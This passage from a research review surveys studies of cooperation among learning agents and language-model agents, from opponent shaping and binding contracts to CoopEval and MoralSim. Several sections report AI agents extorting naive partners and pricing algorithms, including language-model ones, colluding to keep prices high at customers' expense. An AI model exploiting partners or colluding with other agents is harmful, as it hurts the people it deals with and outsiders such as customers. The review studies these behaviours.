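When two extortionate agents met, further training made both more cooperative. An agent that returns 60% of favours, as in the earlier example, gives its partner a reason to help more often. When both agents do this, each learns to cooperate more.

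This process needs a mixed population. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only with each other, the agents kept defecting against each other. None of them changed its policy during a sequence, so they could not discover that reciprocity could teach a partner to cooperate. When the group also included naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other. Playing against naive learners led them from defection to extortion, and playing against each other then led them to cooperate.

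LOLA can combine both influences in a single calculation. It simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real agent, which is itself trying to shape its opponent. After many steps it no longer does, and only the incentive to extort remains. In tests by Meulemans and colleagues, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead did badly against each other because each tried to extort the other.

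Learning-aware agents can also exploit others in more complicated games. In a two-player version of Clean Up, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to use a freezing beam less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods. Pairs of learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly than pairs trained by those methods.

### Learning about a partner during the game

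Meulemans and colleagues had to keep naive learners separate from learning-aware agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way for the same agent to play both roles. They used sequence models, which are neural networks that base each choice on everything so far in the game. Such a network can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many games.

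Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in Foerster and colleagues' experiment. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with donation-game payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1. Perfectly rational players who knew the length of the game would defect throughout, by backward induction, but Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no fixed end. Agents were not told who their partner was and had to infer its strategy from its choices.

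The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. In the first, a standard method, each agent independently learned to increase its own reward. In the second, the agent learned to predict the course of a game, simulated 15 rounds ahead, and shifted its choices towards those it predicted would bring more reward. Agents learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. The results were averaged over ten training runs with different random starting points.

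The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent which one it faced, or that it faced another learner, so it didn't have to work out its partner's strategy during the game. The researchers therefore think that cooperation depended on agents having to infer whom they were playing with.

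To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained agents for each step separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify each one and find the response that earned the most reward within a single game. The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, which learned extortion by exploiting the way the frozen agent adapted. Finally, two extortionate agents trained against each other and moved towards cooperation. With the standard algorithm, however, some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

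Weis and colleagues suggest that the way their selfish agents learned to cooperate could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. But their agents were small recurrent networks that learned one game with two actions. Deployed language models learn from human text and from training on many tasks, so they may cooperate or defect for unrelated reasons. They may also know whom they are dealing with, and in this experiment agents with that knowledge defected. The experiment therefore does not show whether deployed models will learn to cooperate in this way.

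### Shaping a language model

A language model can shape how another model learns, though it may end up exploiting that model. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, to play repeated games of 20 rounds. A naive copy updated after each game, while the "shaper" updated only after five games and had a count of the earlier outcomes in those games in its prompt.

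Two naive learners learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and got 1 each per round. When a shaper played against a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, which is less than the opponent would have got from mutual defection. During training, the shaper at first cooperated often, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. A naive learner given a similar summary of past outcomes did not exploit its opponent in this way.

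Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, and their average reward was 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, since it earned most when both hunted the stag.

In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed a shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The shaper then led its partner to mutual cooperation. Changing the payoffs this way is closer to adding a social reward than to getting a selfish agent to cooperate. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but that would have given it an incentive to cooperate while its partner defected.

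The experiments paired one shaper with a naive learner, so they did not test whether two language models trying to extort each other would end up cooperating. The models could communicate only through their moves, but language models outside the laboratory can also make promises and threats.

### Learning to pay for cooperation

An agent can influence another more directly by paying it, as Anna does when she gives Ben part of what his help brings her. If each offers the other 1.5 per act of help, both help, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2.

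An ordinary reinforcement learner has difficulty discovering such offers, because a payment reduces the giver's reward immediately, while the recipient may change its behaviour only after many learning updates, often in later games. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, solved this problem by giving each agent a separate function that sets its payments to the others. After the recipients have learned from the payments, the giver measures the change in its own reward from the game and adjusts the function to increase that reward minus the amount paid.

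Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a simple prisoner's dilemma, and their experiments gave nearly the same result. But when one of these agents played with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The players' combined reward was higher than under mutual defection but lower than under mutual cooperation.

Unequal roles can be useful when a task requires different jobs. In a two-player version of Escape Room, in which only one agent has to pull the lever, the agents learned to reward whichever one pulled it, and their combined reward approached the maximum of 9. Adding a "give reward" action to standard learners sometimes worked too, but the results varied greatly between runs. In Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined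 reward was nearly as high as that of agents under central control, and considerably higher than that of inequity-averse agents.

Late in training, the agent that ate the apples also rewarded cleaning attempts that missed the waste, perhaps because its usual partner no longer missed. Agents in these experiments could not refuse rewards from others, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents might use such rewards to exploit each other.

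### Binding contracts

An agent that pays others voluntarily can stop. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead lets agents agree to binding transfers before a game begins. One agent proposes a contract that specifies who pays whom after each possible action, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still choose any action, but the contract changes their rewards.

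Suppose Anna and Ben agree that anyone who defects must pay t to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out. When Ben cooperates, Anna gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. When he defects, she gets −1 + t by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if t is above 1. For any cost and benefit, the condition for cooperation to be dominant is

t > c.

The table shows the payoffs when t = 1.5.

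| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both players have a reason to sign the contract, because each can expect 2 with it and 0 without it. If they both cooperate, neither has to pay.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a more general result for games in which every agent can see the full state. If agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The researchers also trained agents to propose and accept contracts in games such as Harvest and Clean Up. With a training method designed for this purpose, the agents' total reward came close to that of a central controller or exceeded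 it.

The theorem does not guarantee a fair division. If Anna added a signing fee of 2 to her proposal, Ben would end up with 0 whether he signed or not, and she would get 4. In the equilibria that the theorem describes, the proposer takes the whole gain in this way.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can break a contract. A simulation can enforce this by changing the agents' rewards directly. Outside a simulation, someone would have to observe what the agents did and collect the payments, and an agent that could hide its defection would still have a reason to defect.

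A contract can be easier to write if it refers to rewards instead of actions. In reward exchange, for example, agents commit once, in advance, to share their future rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) also considers agreements in which agents give different shares to different partners. With the right arrangement, some dilemmas become no harder to solve as the group grows, while in others agents may have to give away almost all their rewards. These contracts still require someone to enforce the transfers.

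### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation can benefit all the agents in a game while harming people outside it. Suppose Anna and Ben are rival shopkeepers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. A shopkeeper who cuts prices gains 1, and the other loses 3. If both keep prices high, each earns 2 more than if both cut them. But that money comes from their customers, who pay at least 4 more in total. Customers lose even more if high prices lead some of them to go without.

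Pricing algorithms can learn this kind of cooperation without instructions to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. So independent learners do not always learn to defect, although these agents needed very long training.

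High prices alone do not prove that algorithms have learned to punish price cuts. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) attributes such prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the agents had not tried enough alternatives to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedies may differ.

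Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This fits the idea that the software weakened competition, but the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing behaviour which stations used it.

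In simulated markets, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models also reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*).

Contracts could make this problem worse. If Anna and Ben agreed that whoever cut prices must pay the other 1.5, both would keep prices high, for the same reason that the earlier contract made them cooperate. The theorem about contracts includes only the rewards of the agents in the game, so by its measure this agreement would be an improvement unless the customers were players too.

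## Cooperation among language-model agents

Companies now use large language models as agents that act for people and sometimes deal with other agents. It is easy to confuse two questions about these agents: whether they act as if others' outcomes matter even when they gain nothing by it, and which rules lead them to cooperate when they are trying to earn points for themselves. If researchers tell a model to maximise its points, they can learn which rules make cooperation worthwhile, but not what the model would have done without that instruction.

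### Dividing money with a stranger

The dictator game is a simple test of unenforced generosity, because the recipient cannot respond. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave it to eight models from eight companies, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each ten times. They also varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

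Most models usually split the money equally. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite, or about 20% by Fehr and Charness's estimate. When the models didn't split the money equally, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 kept more than half fairly often.

Some answers depended on details that should not matter. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less so. Short system prompts made little difference to most models, but a long one written for DeepSeek's model made Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini more generous. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

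Concern for the recipient would not depend on an abbreviation. The models also gave up no real money, because their ten dollars existed only in the prompt, whereas experimenters usually pay human participants. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several explanations for the equal splits, including biases from training, the absence of any self-interest, and a reliance on fairness as a safe answer, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

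### Generous and selfish features inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal causes of altruistic choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of 100 units on average. When the researchers changed one word of the prompt to describe the decision-maker as generous or selfish, it gave 49.1% and 22.1% respectively.

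Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what had changed inside the model. These tools break down a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, or 0.024% of the total. Some of these made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others "zero" and "minimal".

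The researchers then tested whether these features affected the model's choices. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with their activity under the selfish prompt. Doing this to 328 features associated with tasks that need several steps of reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 features associated with quick judgments reduced it by only 1.0 point. The reverse replacement, under the selfish prompt, increased giving.

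They also combined the differences into a single direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity while it answered a neutral prompt. This changed its behavior in other games too. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 2.8% when they pushed it in the selfish direction. Offers in the ultimatum game and contributions to a public good also rose with the generous push and fell with the selfish one, while answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

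In this model, generous choices in different games share some internal causes, but these need not amount to concern for the other player. The researchers found the features by asking the model to play generous and selfish characters, so the features may represent a way of behaving that the model can adopt on request. Pushing the features harder in the generous direction moved the model's gifts in the dictator game towards an equal split, whereas an altruist who put a fixed weight *w* above 1 on the recipient's payoff would give everything away. Such an altruist would also be more willing to send money in the trust game, where the amount sent is normally tripled, but the model sent much less there than in the dictator game. A learned rule about dividing money equally seems to fit these results better than a fixed concern for the recipient's payoff.

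### Managing a shared resource

Unlike the dictator game, in which one model makes one choice, the GovSim simulation built by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues has five agents, all running the same model, share a resource and repeatedly decide how much to harvest. The resource lasts only if they leave enough of it to recover. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports that only the most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success.

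The failures were not necessarily selfish, since even agents that cared only about their own harvests would have reason to hold back if they expected to keep harvesting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) raises the possibility that the models could not foresee the long-term effects of their choices. To address this, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling each agent how much the group could safely take and that the resource would shrink if everyone took more.

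The added sentence resembles the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone did the same, but it also gives the agents a number they might not have worked out for themselves. If the number led them to harvest less, they might simply be planning better.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary language models in SanctSim, a public goods game with optional sanctions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The result is unexpected because the most capable models did best in GovSim.

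Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to it. The simulation multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In one of the two groups, members could also spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The prompts contained the rules but no goal.

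The table below shows the results. Agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer are classed as free riders. The human figures come from the experiment that the researchers based their design on.

| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | – | 93% by the end |
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
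| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. The models also differ in size and training, so the results do not show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The best comparison is between the three versions of o3-mini, which differ only in how much reasoning they do. Their average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, and no agent was a free rider at medium effort. The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run.

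One possible explanation is that reasoning models tend to maximise any number of points or dollars. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied choices such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so someone who maximises expected money takes it. Models that reasoned before answering usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, even without being told to. In a public goods game, the same habit would lead to free-riding. But these gambles involved no other player, so the link with cooperation is a conjecture.

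Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the agents to explain their choices. An o1-mini agent argued that free-riding would maximise its own gain. A Llama agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings and, "by extension, my own payoff". Each token returned much less than one token to its contributor, so this was wrong unless other agents rewarded the contribution, a possibility the agent also mentioned. Some of the most cooperative agents may therefore have misunderstood the payoffs, as many human participants seem to.

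Humans and models also enforced cooperation differently. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model gave more rewards than punishments.

### Adding a moral reason to cooperate

A model that contributes generously in one game may defect in another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, which uses repeated two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The prompts again set no goal. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in some games a low payoff could end the simulation early.

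Some prompts described only the game, while others added a moral reason to cooperate. In one of three stories, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI developers could gain users by training on data that violated people's privacy. In the third, two manufacturers could choose a cheaper process that harmed the environment.

The table compares average cooperation in MoralSim with the share of tokens that the same models contributed in SanctSim.

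| Model | SanctSim | MoralSim, no moral story | MoralSim, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 46–63% | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | – | 0% | 8% |

Llama contributed almost everything in SanctSim but cooperated only a fifth of the time in MoralSim without a moral story. DeepSeek-V3's figures were 72% and 6%. Part of the difference comes from the opponents in MoralSim, half of whom always defected, so a strict conditional cooperator would cooperate only about half the time. Sanctions may also have encouraged contributions in SanctSim. Neither study's figures measure how cooperative a model is in general.

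The gap between reasoning and ordinary models is also less clear here. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which scored lowest, are reasoning models, but so is o3-mini, which did about as well as Llama.

A moral story increased cooperation in every model. The increase could come from concern for whoever would be harmed or from following a rule, such as keeping a contract. Most models cooperated most in the contract story, where defection hurt only the other player, and least in the privacy story, where defection hurt people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, because the contract was between partners while the privacy story was about competitors.

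All nine models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the simulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most likely to match its opponent's previous choice. Prompt wording mattered less than in the dictator game. When the researchers paraphrased some of the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

### Playing against a copy

Even a selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate with another agent that runs the same model. Suppose Anna and Ben are exact copies in the same situation, so either both will cooperate or both will defect. In the donation game, Anna can then expect a payoff of 2 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. If she asks the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone did the same, the answer is also a prediction of what will happen.

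Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when they think they are playing against themselves. In their public goods game, two models played 20 rounds, each receiving 10 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. The researchers told the models either that the opponent was another AI agent or, falsely, that it was the same model. They also told each model to put collective welfare first or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

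The next table shows how average contributions changed when the models thought they were playing themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning.

| Model | Both told to put collective welfare first | Both told to maximise own payoff | Collective welfare, second experiment | Own payoff, second experiment |
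|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models instructed to be selfish contributed 2 to 3 points more, as the argument about copies would predict. But models instructed to put collective welfare first contributed less, which that argument does not explain. The increase among selfish models also almost disappeared in the second experiment.

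In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to put collective welfare first, now contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told it was playing copies of itself. Long and Teplica are unsure what causes these differences. They suspect that models take into account their opponents' similar abilities, but the models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning. A partner's identity evidently can affect how much a model contributes, but we cannot yet predict whether it will raise or lower contributions.

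### Rules for agents that maximise their own points

A designer may not need to know what agents value if the rules make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

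The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This is the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players decides whether to contribute 1 unit, which returns 0.5 to everyone.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to invest while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing.
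- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both get the lower one, but the player who named it gains $2 and the other loses $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other by a dollar, which drives the price down to $2.

Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models in each game, first without any extra rule and then with each of the rules below. They repeated each combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. To compare the games, they rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

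| Rule | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers had instructed every agent to maximise its own points, so the score of 0.07 is not evidence that the models have selfish dispositions. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. An altruistic person who agreed to play for points on someone else's behalf might also defect.

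CoopEval does not settle whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues point out that recent models defected whether or not they used reasoning, unlike the non-reasoning models in SanctSim. But SanctSim's prompts, unlike CoopEval's, set no goal, so the difference may come from the instructions. GPT-4o was the only CoopEval model that often cooperated without an extra rule, doing so about half the time in every game except the public goods game. This may not have been generosity, because the model sometimes identified the best choice and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

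In theory, each of these rules can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, although one version of reputation does so only under a weaker definition of equilibrium. In repeated play, for example, the chance of another round was 0.8, well above the threshold of *c*/*b* = 1/2 for this prisoner's dilemma. The large differences in the scores therefore reflect how well the models used the rules. But some of the averages are imprecise, with reported margins of ±0.14 for repeated play and ±0.08 for mediators, so the difference between those two could easily be due to chance.

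### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to choose for them. Its plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated. Suppose Anna and Ben are playing the donation game and can each delegate to a mediator. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. The table shows Anna's payoffs with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Anna's choice | Ben delegates | Ben defects | Ben cooperates without delegating |
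|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Cooperate without delegating** | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse for Anna than defecting, and it brings her 2 more if Ben delegates too. She doesn't have to trust Ben, because the mediator will defect on her behalf if he doesn't delegate. They don't need to meet again or pay each other, but they do have to trust the mediator to carry out its plan. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

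In CoopEval, the agents had to design the mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a design, all of them voted for the designs they approved of, and the design with the most votes took effect. They chose contracts the same way, except that each agent could still refuse to sign the winning contract.

A group often needed only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators would have made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did. Contracts were less effective in the trust game, where those proposed by most models worked only 50–67% of the time.

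Contracts did better than mediators mainly because the weaker models used contracts more reliably. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, but players nearly always accepted the winning contract. Contracts can also redistribute the gains. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

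### Selection among models

People who use agents may switch from models that earn little to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and letting those with above-average payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. The simulation changed each model's share of the population but not the models themselves.

Without an extra rule, selection reduced the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors exploited GPT-4o until it disappeared from the population. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection increased the score to almost 1. In the donation game, for example, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators when there is no mediator. When cooperators delegate to a mediator, defectors earn nothing from them, so selection favours delegating. Selection also favours fair-minded people when their preferences are visible,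 but a mediator protects cooperators even when nobody can tell what kind of agent a partner is.

Selection can also reverse a model's ranking. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common, but the second-lowest by the end of the simulation. A model that does well among weak partners may do badly once those partners are gone. The simulation assumes that users care only about points and that no one introduces a new model designed to exploit the survivors.

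### Why reputation may have failed

Reputation helped much less than the other rules. Agents met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in the last three rounds. In one version, they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, the kind of information the standing rule requires. Yet the average score was 0.23 with this extra information and 0.32 without it, although the margins of error overlap.

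In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the researchers showed agents fewer past rounds, possibly because the agents had trouble using long histories. It also worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts for self-interested players. This suggests the agents were not weighing the future value of a good record.

Apart from Gemini, the models also defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many agents had a record of defection from the start. Agents defected 80–100% of the time when they met a partner who had just defected. When partners change, a few early defectors can therefore lead to defection in many later encounters.

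Good behaviour brought little reward either. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned uncertainty about other players but never reciprocity. Nobody had given them a shared norm for judging each other, so each had to work out what a past defection meant. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing versions of reputation that state a norm explicitly. If cooperation then rose, the problem would be agreeing on a norm rather than using reputations.

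### From games to deployed agents

Long and Teplica warn that their results do not generalise to real risks, because the game is a small "toy setting" with nothing at stake. The other experiments have much the same limits. The prompts state the rules and payoffs, and the models have probably read about some of these games many times. Tewolde and colleagues think this familiarity may be one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. In real use, an agent that negotiates with suppliers or shares computing power with other agents must first notice that its choices affect anyone else. It also has a goal from its user, who may or may not want it to be generous. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and companies have released more capable ones since.

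Researchers could study properties of agents that should matter in many settings, instead of counting how often agents cooperate in one game. These might include how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs, whether it keeps promises, and whether it will accept a loss to hurt someone. Researchers could estimate a property in one setting and check whether it predicts what the agent does in another.

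Researchers could vary how much a gift is worth to the recipient. Suppose *w* is the weight Anna puts on Ben's payoff relative to her own. If each unit she gives becomes 4 units for Ben, she gives when *w* is above 1/4. If it becomes a quarter of a unit, she gives when *w* is above 4. An agent with a stable concern for others should therefore change its choices at a predictable point. Zhang and colleagues used both multipliers, but to test whether the internal features they studied affected giving, not to estimate *w*.

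This approach works only if agents have stable properties to measure. Llama's very different behaviour in SanctSim and MoralSim, and Gemini's response to the abbreviation "BTC", give reason to doubt that they do. A model may not give other people's payoffs a fixed weight, and may only have habits that different prompts bring out. But the steering experiments suggest that some of these habits carry over from one game to another, so their stability is worth testing in realistic tasks.

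Researchers would also need to ask who benefits from an agent's cooperation. CoopEval's score counts only the players' payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the rules they tested could also help agents collude at others' expense.
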